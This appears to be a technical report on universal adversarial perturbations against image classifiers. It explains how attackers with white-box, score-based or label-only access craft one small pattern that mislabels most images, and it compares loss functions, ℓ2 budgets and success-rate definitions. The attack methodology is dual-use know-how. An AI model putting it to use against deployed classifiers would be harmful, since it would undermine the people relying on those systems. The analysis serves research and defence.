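# Universal adversarial perturbations against image classifiers under an ℓ2 budget: objective, success rate and black-box search

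## What a universal perturbation is and what the attacker can see

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most images it is added to. For example, adding the same pattern to a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a ship can change the classifier's label for both, though a person would hardly notice the difference in either. An attacker with access to the network's internals can compute such a pattern fairly easily. The task is harder for an attacker who can only send images to the classifier and read its outputs, and who must keep the pattern within a fixed size.

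An image is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, so it is a point x in d-dimensional space. The classifier is a function f that maps x to K scores, one per class, and the predicted label k(x) is the class with the highest score. In a neural network the raw scores are called logits, and a final softmax step usually converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where they tie for the highest score, and changing the label means moving x across a boundary.

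For an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker looks for the shortest vector s(x) that changes the label of a single image x, so that k(x + s(x)) ≠ k(x). Length is measured by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, so the length of s(x) is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. This distance is usually tiny for a network without special defences. The attacker has to solve the problem again for each new image. A universal perturbation δ is a single vector used for every x, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) notes that it works without access to the exact input, which a per-image perturbation requires.

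Much of the work on query-only attacks uses two small datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784 and K = 10. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. With three colour channels, d = 3,072. Image size matters to an attacker who has only queries, because finding out how a score reacts to each pixel value separately takes at least one query per value. A colour photograph at the usual resolution for larger networks (224 by 224 pixels) has about 150,000 values.

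### The 2017 definition and algorithm

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one small vector could fool a strong classifier on nearly all natural images. They called a vector v universal if it meets two conditions, for images x drawn at random from the distribution of natural images:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The number ξ is the maximum size of the perturbation vector in the attacker's chosen norm, and δ is the largest share of images on which the perturbation may fail to fool the classifier. This δ is a probability, but most later papers write δ for the perturbation itself. The rest of this report follows the later papers and writes r for the budget ξ.

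The second condition compares the classifier's labels before and after the change without using the true label, so an image that was misclassified from the start can still count as fooled. The probability is over the whole distribution, so a vector that flips only the images used to build it is not universal in this sense. *BackWeak* (2025) still uses this definition, but also requires the changed image's pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

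Their algorithm builds the vector up image by image, from a crafting set of n images and a starting vector of zero.

1. Take the next image xᵢ and check whether the current v already changes its label. If it does, move on.
2. If it does not, compute the smallest extra push Δvᵢ for which k(xᵢ + v + Δvᵢ) differs from k(xᵢ).
3. Add the push to v.
4. Project the sum back into the allowed set, which means replacing it with the nearest vector of norm at most ξ. For the ℓ2 norm this only shortens the vector: if its norm exceeds ξ, multiply it by ξ divided by that norm.
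5. After a full pass, count the crafting images whose label v now changes. Stop if the share has reached 1 − δ; otherwise go round again.

Step 2 uses DeepFool, an earlier method that treats the nearest boundary as a flat plane, steps across it, and repeats until the label flips. Several passes are necessary because a change made for a later image, or the shortening in step 4, may undo the effect on an earlier one. The loop is not guaranteed to end. The aim was to find a universal perturbation that was small enough, not the smallest one. Shuffling the crafting images into different orders produced nearly perpendicular vectors for the same network, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

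The main test used ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, with 10,000 training images to craft the perturbations and the 50,000 validation images to test them. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the perturbations changed the predicted label of between 82.0% (GoogLeNet) and 90.3% (VGG-16) of validation images across six networks. The average validation image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so the budget is about 4% of that, or roughly five grey levels per pixel value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, which caps the change to any single pixel value, the rates ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. The rates on the crafting images were almost the same as on the validation images, so the perturbations were not simply overfitted to the crafting images. Even 500 crafting images, one for every two classes, gave a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's predicted label on more than 30% of validation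 images.

Those networks are long out of date, but their results are still the target for later black-box work, which tries, with far less information, to change most labels using a perturbation of a few per cent of the image's norm.

### Why one vector can fool many images

It is not obvious that such a vector should exist, because each image has its own nearest boundary in its own direction, and in 150,000 dimensions two unrelated directions are almost certain to be close to perpendicular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random vectors of norm 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of the validation images, while the universal perturbation fooled it on about 85% at the same norm. To flip a given image, random noise needs a norm of about √d times the image's distance to the boundary. For these photographs the required norm was about 20,000, ten times the budget. The boundaries around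 different images must therefore have something in common.

To look for it, the team used the fact that the shortest push s(x) meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near x. They computed s(x) for many validation images, scaled each to length one, and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how much of the columns lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They fall off quickly when the columns lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, and slowly when the columns point in all directions. (In a two-class linear classifier, all the columns are parallel because there is one flat boundary.) The measured values fell off much faster than those of a matrix with random columns. The team then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, and it fooled the classifier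 on nearly 38% of a separate set of images.

Correlated normals therefore raise the success rate from 10% to 38%, still far short of 85%. The team attributed the gap to the algorithm, which searches the subspace for a good direction, whereas the test picked one at random. Their follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), suggests that this explanation overstated the role of the normals. It proves one theorem for decision boundaries that are flat near each image and another for boundaries that curve.

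Suppose the decision boundaries are flat, their normals lie close to a subspace of m dimensions, and every image is at distance 1 from its boundary. Then some vector of norm about √m, up to a constant that grows with the share of images to be fooled, changes most labels if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each image. Without that choice, a vector can flip only one side of a two-class linear classifier, which is half the images if the classes are balanced. The normals of a linear classifier with K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions, so with ten classes √m is at most 3, while random noise on CIFAR-10 needs a norm of about √3,072 ≈ 55. In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, so the bound is too loose to explain the small vectors that the algorithm finds.

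In the curved case, the relevant directions are those along which the boundary bends towards the image, which the team calls positive curvature. If the boundary near most images has curvature of at least κ along most directions of one shared m-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation of norm about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ exists, and a random vector from that subspace is likely to be one. The team tested this with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They estimated the most positively curved shared directions from only 100 training images, drew random vectors from their span, and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs. The resulting perturbations fooled nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2017 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images, and random vectors from the span of the normals could not reach such rates. For LeNet, then, curvature explains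 universal perturbations better than correlated normals do.

Positive curvature may not be the right summary for modern networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundaries around CIFAR-10 test images for residual networks. With ordinary training, the average curvature close to the images tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the image. This does not refute the 2017 result, because they found curvatures of both signs at every boundary point and searched for the nearest boundary directions of each image separately. A few positively curved directions shared across images could therefore exist even though the average is negative. They also found that the distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly from the single closest direction to subspaces of up to 50 dimensions. This makes universal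 perturbations less surprising, because a shared vector can more easily fool an image with dozens of nearby boundary directions than an image with one.

A rival explanation, from the 2020 paper *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, is based on the network's output. Zhang, Benz and colleagues fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the sum of the two. They then computed the Pearson correlation (1 for a perfect linear relation, 0 for none) between the full logit vector of each part and that of the sum. A high value for one part means that this part largely determines the output. They tested the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images added together. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images, and that image had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

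For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" on the network VGG-19, the logits of the perturbed image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the original image, although a person sees only the original image. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation carries the dominant feature and that images act like noise on top of it. Perturbations made for a single image showed the opposite pattern, with the perturbation acting like noise. Untargeted universal perturbations, which may change the label to anything, still dominated the image, but by less. Most black-box attacks look for this kind, so the conclusion applies to them only loosely.

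If images are mere noise, the attacker's choice of crafting images should matter little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by crafting targeted perturbations for ImageNet networks on photographs from other collections. On VGG-16, perturbations crafted on ImageNet sent 75.0% of test images into the target class, averaged over eight targets, and those crafted on three other collections sent between 73.4% and 75.1%. On other networks, using a collection of scenes lowered the success rate by up to six or seven points. Blank white images and pure Gaussian noise did worse than photographs, so the crafting images must contribute something that plain noise does not.

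*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) examines how targeted universal perturbations change the activations inside a network. It treats a layer's activations as a probability distribution and computes the entropy, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. Across seven networks, one of them trained on CIFAR-10, perturbed images had normal entropy in the early layers and abnormally low entropy in the deep ones, close to that of the perturbation fed in by itself. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network to label artificial low-entropy images correctly reduced the share of images that the perturbation sent to its target from 93.3% to 3.1%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points. These results support the idea that a few dominant features cause the misclassification, at least for targeted perturbations.

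*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) connects the boundary account with the feature account. It plots class scores as an image moves along the most curved shared directions of several networks. On CIFAR-10, moving along one such direction turned almost any image into a "frog". The curve of the frog score kept its shape from image to image and only shifted up or down, so the direction's effect on the score was nearly independent of the rest of the picture. This fits both accounts. The direction adds a similar amount to the frog score of every image, as a dominant feature would, and the boundaries between "frog" and the other classes therefore all lean the same way, so their normals are correlated. The networks also kept much of their accuracy on images projected onto a modest number of the most curved directions, whether the curvature was positive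 or negative, which suggests that the directions that fool a network are largely the ones it uses to classify.

Zhang and colleagues write that the result of Jetley's team aligns well with theirs, but they explain universal perturbations differently. They argue that a perturbation works because it contains strong features of some class, and that ordinary gradient descent on the logits can find one without any appeal to the curvature of the boundary. The 2017 team had seen a sign of this without drawing the conclusion. On GoogLeNet, their perturbation moved most classes to a handful of dominant labels, which they guessed must occupy large regions of image space. The disagreement matters little for crafting a perturbation, since under either explanation there are shared directions to find, and they take up a small part of the space.

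### Three levels of access

The 2017 algorithm needs the derivative of the scores with respect to every pixel value, so it needs the network's weights, which many attackers would not have. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Under query access, the attacker submits inputs and receives predictions, which NIST notes may be labels or the model's confidences.

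This report distinguishes three levels of access by what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can compute exact gradients. With score-based access, each query returns the score or probability of every class. A small change to δ produces a small change in these scores, so the attacker can tell whether a perturbation is slightly better or worse before any label changes. With label-only access, also called hard-label or decision-based, each query returns only the predicted class, so the attacker learns nothing from a small change to δ unless an image crosses the decision boundary. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) describes a typical score-based attack. It searches for one perturbation shared by all images of a single class and judges each candidate by comparing the log-probability of the true class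 with that of the most probable wrong class.

An attacker with no query access can still craft a perturbation on their own network, which may also fool the target. In the 2017 experiments, a perturbation made for VGG-19 under the ℓ∞ cap fooled between 53.6% and 73.5% of images on the five other networks, and one made for GoogLeNet fooled between 39.2% and 46.2%. These rates are respectable for an attack without queries, but well below those achieved with direct access.

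Queries take time and money, and a long burst of near-identical images may attract notice. If a per-image attack uses c queries per image, attacking N images takes c × N queries. A universal attack uses b queries to craft one perturbation, regardless of N. For example, if crafting took a million queries and a per-image attack took a thousand per image, the universal attack would use fewer queries in total for more than 1,000 images. Crafting takes many queries because one image's response reveals little about the others, so the attacker has to try each candidate δ on a batch of images, with one query per image.

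Once the attacker has crafted the perturbation, attacking a new image only requires adding the perturbation and perhaps clipping pixel values to the valid range. This takes no further queries, and the attacker doesn't need to know the image in advance, so the crafting can happen long before the attack. The attacker can reuse the perturbation for as long as the owner leaves the classifier unchanged, but it works on only some unseen images.

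## The objective and the ℓ2 budget

The attacker wants a single perturbation δ, with ℓ2 norm at most r, that makes the classifier k mislabel as many of the n crafting images as possible. The natural quantity to minimise is the number of images xᵢ for which k(xᵢ + δ) still equals the true label yᵢ. Counting them takes n queries for each δ and requires only the predicted labels.

This count is a step function of δ, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. An attacker who takes small steps and observes only the count has no advantage over one with label-only access. With ten images and a step of length 0.001, the count can change only if at least one image lies within 0.001 of a decision boundary.

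### The margin loss

Score-based attacks therefore replace the count with a quantity that changes smoothly. Write fⱼ(x) for the score of class j. The margin of image i is

gᵢ(δ) = f_y(xᵢ + δ) − max over j ≠ y of fⱼ(xᵢ + δ), with y = yᵢ.

An image's margin is positive while the classifier is right, zero at a tie, and negative once some wrong class has the highest score. Averaging the margins over the crafting images gives an objective for the whole set.

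The margin should be computed from logits or log-probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so both give the same margin. If the true class has probability 0.70 and the best wrong class 0.20, the margin is log(0.70/0.20) ≈ 1.25. A difference in raw probabilities barely changes when the network is confident. For example, when the logit margin of a two-class network falls from 12 to 10, the probability of the true class falls only from 0.999994 to 0.999955. A service that rounds to four decimals would return 1.0000 and 0.0000 both times, and the attacker could not compute the log margin.

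There are two common versions of the loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*, put a floor under the margin:

max(gᵢ(δ), −κ), with κ ≥ 0.

This is the hinged form. Once the wrong class leads by κ, pushing the image further no longer lowers the loss. Chen and colleagues set κ = 0, so an image stops counting as soon as it is mislabelled, and the average reaches its minimum of zero only when no image has a positive margin. Ye, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization*, use a loss with no floor:

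log F_y(x′ᵢ) − log( max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ(x′ᵢ) ),

where x′ᵢ is the perturbed image and Fⱼ is the classifier's output for class j. They describe F as a log-probability or a raw score, but since the formula takes the logarithm itself, F has to be positive, as a probability is. With probabilities the expression is simply the margin gᵢ.

The distinction matters when a perturbation affects some images more than others. Suppose there are three images, and the current perturbation fools only the first. The attacker can replace it with A, which pushes the first image far past its decision boundary but makes the other two slightly harder to fool, or with B, which pushes all three just past their boundaries.

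| | Margins of the three images | Mislabelled | Unhinged average | Hinged average (κ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | −1, 1, 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A | −7, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 of 3 | −1.33 | 1.00 |
| B | −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 | 3 of 3 | −0.23 | 0.00 |

Without the hinge, an attacker who minimises the average picks A. A lowers the average by 1.67, but the whole drop comes from an image the classifier already got wrong, and the classifier still gets the other two right. With the hinge, A is worse than the current perturbation and B reaches the minimum.

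For κ > 0, a low hinged average even guarantees a minimum number of successes. The quantity (max(gᵢ, −κ) + κ)/κ is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every image whose margin is zero or more. Its average is therefore at least the share of images that the classifier still gets right:

share still correct ≤ 1 + (hinged average)/κ.

With κ = 1, a hinged average of −0.9 means that the classifier still labels at most 10% of the images correctly. This bound is loose, and there is no such bound at κ = 0. For example, if a thousand images each have a margin of 0.001, their hinged average is only 0.001, yet the classifier labels all of them correctly.

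The unhinged loss has advantages too. With κ = 0, an image well past its boundary has a hinged loss of exactly zero before and after a small step, so the queries spent on it don't help choose the next update. If the attacker has already fooled nine images in ten, about nine queries in ten are wasted. Because these images don't influence the update, it may also move some of them back across the boundary, which is one reason to choose κ > 0. The hinge also adds a kink to the loss at −κ, while the convergence proofs of Ye and colleagues assume a smooth loss. Removing the hinge doesn't fully meet that assumption, because the maximum over the wrong classes also has kinks where the runner-up class changes.

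The harm from the missing hinge depends on how similarly the images respond to a step. If a step lowers every margin by about the same amount, the unhinged average and the success count improve together. The frog curves of Jetley, Lord and Torr suggest that this is roughly what happens along some shared directions. The situation in the table can arise more easily with images from ten different classes. Ye and colleagues sensibly judge their attack by its success rate, since the loss alone could not reveal the problem.

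### A price on size or a limit on size

The loss says nothing yet about the length of δ, and an attacker with no restriction on length could simply paint over every image. The first option is to put a price on size:

minimise λ · (1/n) Σᵢ max(gᵢ(δ), −κ) + ‖δ‖₂².

This is the penalty form, and Chen and colleagues use it for both single-image and universal attacks. The other option is to set a limit:

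minimise (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

This is the hard constraint. Ye and colleagues use this form but apply the limit to a transformed variable, which has consequences discussed below. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Alternating Loss Functions* (Şen, 2022) calls attacks of the first type minimisation attacks and those of the second type norm-bounded attacks.

λ is the most squared length the attacker will add to reduce the loss by one unit. In an idealised example with one image, the margin starts at 4 and falls by 1 for each unit of length in the best direction. With κ = 0 and a perturbation of length t, the objective is λ · max(4 − t, 0) + t². For λ below 8, the minimum lies at t = λ/2, before the boundary. With λ = 2, the attacker stops at length 1, where the margin is still 3, and the attack fails. For λ of 8 or more, the minimum lies at t = 4, on the boundary, and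 raising λ further, even to 800, does not move it.

Now suppose that the margin of a second, more robust classifier falls by only 0.5 per unit of length, so that fooling it takes a length of 8. With λ = 10, the attack on the first classifier succeeds at length 4, while the attack on the second stops at length 2.5 and fails. The same λ gives two different lengths, and the attacker could not know either in advance because they depend on how steeply the classifier's scores change with the perturbation. The penalty form therefore does not fix a budget. To reach a chosen r, the attacker would have to rerun the search with different values of λ, using more queries each time.

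With many images, λ also determines which ones are worth fooling. With 100 images and λ = 10, each image's loss has a weight of 0.1. If a perturbation of length 4 fools 99 images and the last one needs a length of 6, increasing the length to 6 adds 36 − 16 = 20 to the squared length. The last image's margin would have to be at least 200 to justify this, so the attacker does not try to fool it.

The constant also means different things in different papers. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization via Variance Reduction method*, attack networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the hinged loss and the same squared-length term, but they sum over the images instead of averaging. Their constant C therefore corresponds to λ/n, so the same number is equivalent to a λ n times as large. Chen and colleagues also give an unconstrained version of their problem in which, as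 printed, λ multiplies both the loss and the squared length, so changing it would not affect the balance between them. This must be a slip, since they describe λ as balancing the two.

Chen and colleagues ran four algorithms for 40,000 iterations each on the same penalised problem, a universal perturbation for 100 ImageNet photographs, and the resulting perturbations differed considerably in size. The least successful algorithm fooled the network on 74% of the images with a final squared ℓ2 norm of 67.74 (a norm of 8.2), while the most successful fooled it on 84% with 38.40 (a norm of 6.2). The ranking is clear because the most successful attack also had the smallest perturbation. In their test of separate perturbations for single images, one algorithm succeeded on 82% of the images with an average squared norm of 84.41, and another on 78% with 23.72, so we can't tell which would succeed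 more often at equal size.

A hard constraint answers that question directly, because the attacker picks r beforehand and every method has to work within it. But the attacker gains nothing from using less than the full budget, so the result is not the smallest perturbation that would have worked. The hinge loss suits the penalty form because, once the images are fooled, the squared-length term takes over and shrinks δ until some of them are back at the boundary. An unhinged loss would keep rewarding a longer δ for fooled images, which matters less under a hard constraint because r limits the length.

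Şen fixes the share of images to be fooled instead of the perturbation's length. This share is hard to control because a strong universal perturbation quickly reaches 100%. Şen's algorithms therefore switch during the search between an adversarial loss, which raises the fooling rate, and a loss that shrinks the perturbation. One version chooses the loss based on the fooling rate on the current batch. Another uses the adversarial loss until the fooling rate over a full pass through the data reaches the target. These attacks are white-box, and their result is the perturbation length at a given fooling rate.

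### Keeping pixel values valid

Adding δ to an image can push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making them brighter than white. The simplest remedy is to clip each such pixel to the nearest valid value. Clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, so if ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, the actual change to every image has ℓ2 norm at most r. But clipping wastes part of the perturbation. A negative entry of δ has no effect on a black pixel, and most of an MNIST image is black background.

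Chen and colleagues instead make validity a constraint, requiring xᵢ + δ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 at every pixel of every crafting image. If a pixel is white in one image and black in another, δ must be zero there, because a positive value would push the first image out of range and a negative value the second. Adding crafting images can narrow the allowed range for δ but never widen it. Unseen images may be brighter or darker than the crafting images, so the attacker still has to clip when using the perturbation.

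The third method uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1, and its inverse, arctanh. Let z be the original value of a pixel on the scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The attacker converts it to arctanh(2z), which can be any real number, adds w, and converts back:

z′ = 0.5 · tanh(arctanh(2z) + w).

Setting w = 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and every other w gives a valid value, so the attacker can search over a vector w with one entry per pixel value and ignore the valid range. Chen and colleagues use this form for algorithms that cannot handle constraints. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a universal attack on MNIST, and Ye and colleagues adopted it in 2025.

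### What a bound on w allows

Ye and colleagues combine the tanh form with a hard constraint, and the vector they constrain is w. They describe r as the distortion budget for the perturbation, but the length of w is not the length of the pixel change. The addition rule for tanh gives the change of a single pixel exactly. With t = tanh(w),

z′ − z = t(1 − 4z²) / (2(1 + 2zt)).

The factor 1 − 4z² equals 1 for mid-grey (z = 0) and 0 for black and white, so the same w moves different pixels by very different amounts:

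| Original value z | Change with w = 1 | Change with w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mid-grey) | +0.381 | −0.381 |
| 0.45 (near white) | +0.043 | −0.230 |
| −0.499 (almost black) | +0.006 | −0.001 |
| −0.5 (black) | 0 | 0 |

A pixel at z = 0 becomes 0.5 · tanh(1) = 0.381. For z = 0.45, arctanh(0.9) is 1.472, adding 1 gives 2.472, and 0.5 · tanh(2.472) is 0.493, so the pixel gets brighter by 0.043.

There is still an upper limit on the total change. The slope of 0.5 · tanh(u) is 0.5 · (1 − tanh²(u)), which is never more than 0.5. Moving u by w therefore moves the pixel by at most |w|/2. Squaring this for each pixel, summing, and taking the square root gives

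‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₂/2 ≤ r/2.

Ye and colleagues set r = 10 for MNIST and r = 5 for CIFAR-10, so the ℓ2 norm of the pixel change is at most 5 for MNIST and 2.5 for CIFAR-10. The change comes close to this limit only if the image's pixels are near mid-grey wherever w is large, and if each entry of w is small enough that the curve is almost straight over that step. For example, if r = 5 on CIFAR-10 and w is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, each entry is 0.09. A uniformly mid-grey image then changes by 2.49, while a uniformly near-white image with z = 0.45 changes by 0.44.

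MNIST is an extreme case because most of its pixels are black and many of the others are white or nearly white. For a pixel of exactly −0.5, arctanh(2z) is minus infinity, and adding any finite w leaves it there, so the pixel cannot change. An implementation can avoid the infinity by first moving pixel values slightly inside the range, but the result then depends on how far it moves them. Starting from −0.4999, it takes w = 4.6 to bring a pixel to mid-grey. This uses 4.6² ≈ 21 of the total squared budget of 100 for r = 10, so the whole budget can turn four black pixels grey. Starting from −0.499999, it takes w = 6.9, and the budget is enough for two. The attacker does better to concentrate w on the grey pixels at the edges of the pen strokes, which lie in different places in different images. The limit of 5 for MNIST is therefore correct, but the actual changes may be much smaller.

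The tanh form therefore has no single δ, because all images share w but each has its own pixel change. The attacker must read each pixel's value and apply the formula instead of adding a fixed δ. The attack is universal in that one search covers all images, but it does not fit the 2017 definition.

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues also search over w, but they penalise the squared length of the pixel change in each image, which avoids the confusion about size. Their reported MNIST distortions, from 3.67 to 5.22, are averages over the images on which the attack succeeded. These are also measured in pixel values, so the comparable figure for the MNIST budget of Ye and colleagues is 5, not 10.

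### Converting between units

Papers also use different pixel scales. A perturbation has the same ℓ2 length on the scales from 0 to 1 and from −0.5 to 0.5, because they differ only by a shift, which cancels when one image is subtracted from another. Its length is 255 times as large on the scale from 0 to 255, so the ℓ2 budget of 2,000 in the 2017 experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is 7.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. Some networks also divide each pixel value by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a length measured after that step is four times as large.

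A perturbation's ℓ2 length also depends on the size of the image, because the same small change to every pixel adds up to more in a larger one. Dividing the length by √d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image, gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value. √d is 28 for MNIST, 55.4 for CIFAR-10, and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

The same factor relates ℓ2 budgets to ℓ∞ budgets. The longest perturbation under an ℓ∞ cap of ε changes every pixel value by the full ε, so its ℓ2 norm is ε√d. The usual cap of 0.3 on MNIST allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 allows up to about 3.5. The next table puts the budgets mentioned so far on one scale, with the upper limit r/2 for the two bounds on w.

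| Budget as stated | ℓ2 norm on the unit scale | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ cap of 0.3 | up to 8.4 | up to 77 |
| MNIST, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 10 | up to 5 | up to 46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ cap of 16/255 | up to 3.5 | up to 16 |
| CIFAR-10, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 5 | up to 2.5 | up to 12 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, ℓ2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale | up to 7.8 | up to 5 |

Reading r = 5 on CIFAR-10 as a limit on the pixel change gives 23 grey levels instead of 12, which makes the perturbation look about twice as large as it is. The ImageNet budget is the second largest in the table by ℓ2 length but by far the smallest per pixel, so comparing lengths across datasets with different image sizes is not very informative.

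Every perturbation that obeys the ℓ∞ cap of 0.3 on MNIST has an ℓ2 norm of at most 8.4, but many perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 8.4 break the cap. For example, an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could turn 70 of the 784 pixels from black to white, since 70 changes of size 1 have a norm of √70 ≈ 8.4. That is enough to draw another pen stroke, which might make a person read a different digit too. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of ε√d therefore has at least as much freedom as an ℓ∞ attack with a cap of ε, so a higher success rate for the ℓ2 attack would not show that its search method is better.

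## Attack success rate and how it is measured

The success rates of two attacks with the same budget may not be comparable, because papers differ in which images they count and how they define success.

### Two formulas

Let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For N images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, the fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes:

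fooling rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ + δ) ≠ k(xᵢ) ].

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack:

ASR = Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ) = yᵢ and k(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ ] / Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ) = yᵢ ].

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the fooling rate in 2017. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the attack success rate (ASR) to separate the effect of the attack from the classifier's own mistakes. Seven invented predictions show how the two rates differ.

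| Image | True class | Label before | Label after | Fooling rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | fooled | success |
| 2 | ship | ship | dog | fooled | success |
| 3 | frog | frog | dog | fooled | success |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | not fooled | failure |
| 5 | truck | truck | truck | not fooled | failure |
| 6 | cat | ship | dog | fooled | left out |
| 7 | truck | ship | truck | fooled | left out |

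The fooling rate is 5/7, or 71%, and the ASR is 3/5, or 60%. The fooling rate counts image 7 as a success for the attacker, even though the perturbation corrected the classifier's mistake.

The gap between the two rates is never larger than the classifier's ordinary error rate. If a is the accuracy before the attack and c is the share of already misclassified images whose label changes, then

fooling rate = a · ASR + (1 − a) · c,

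so the two differ by (1 − a)(c − ASR). For a classifier with 99% accuracy that is at most one point, and for one with 82.5% accuracy it could be as much as 17.5.

Papers also report adversarial accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier gets right under attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* applies the attack only to correctly classified images, so adversarial accuracy equals a(1 − ASR), or 2/7 in the table. Sun and colleagues add δ to every image, which gives 3/7 because image 7 now counts as correct.

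Papers do not use the names "ASR" and "fooling rate" consistently. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image classifiers, uses "fooling rate" for what this report calls the ASR. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls its measure ASR but divides by the whole dataset. If images misclassified before the attack count as successes, this gives 4/7 in the table, a third value from the same predictions.

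*SAIPAS* also computes the rate for each class and averages over classes, which can give a different result from the overall rate when classes differ in size. If an attack fools 81 of 90 trucks and 1 of 10 ships, it fools 82% of the images, but the class average is 50%.

### Untargeted and targeted success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the perturbed image any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives it the label t that the attacker chose beforehand. Images that already have label t would count as successes without any attack, so papers leave them out, though not all in the same way. Sun and colleagues leave out images whose true class is t. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) leaves out images that the classifier already labelled t, whatever their true class. If the target is "dog" and the classifier labels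 a ship as a dog both before and after the perturbation, the ship counts as a success under the first rule but is left out under the second.

Untargeted and targeted success rates also have different chance levels. If a perturbation reduced a ten-class classifier to uniform random guessing, the untargeted rate would be 90% and the targeted rate 10%. A 60% success rate is therefore well below chance for an untargeted attack but six times chance for a targeted one.

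### Why 90% keeps coming up

If a test set has equally many correctly classified images from each of ten classes, a perturbation that makes the classifier predict "frog" for every image has an ASR of 90%, because only the frogs are still classified correctly. More generally, the ASR of a perturbation that forces a single label is one minus the share of the counted images that belong to that class. This share is rarely exactly a tenth, because the classifier's accuracy differs between classes. If it correctly classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images but only 800 of 1,000 cats, forcing "cat" gives an ASR of 1 − 800/9,000 = 91.1%.

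The success rate against a linear classifier cannot exceed about 90%. Adding δ to an image changes the score of class j by an amount bⱼ that is the same for every image. If an image is correctly assigned to the class with the largest bⱼ, that class already has the highest score and no other class gains more, so the label cannot change. Every perturbation therefore leaves the labels of at least one class's correctly classified images unchanged. The frog direction that Jetley, Lord and Torr found comes close to this case, since its effect on the frog score hardly depended on the image.

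In a deep network, the effect of δ generally depends on the image, so there is no such ceiling. A perturbation could turn every frog into a deer and everything else into a frog, which would give an ASR of 100%.

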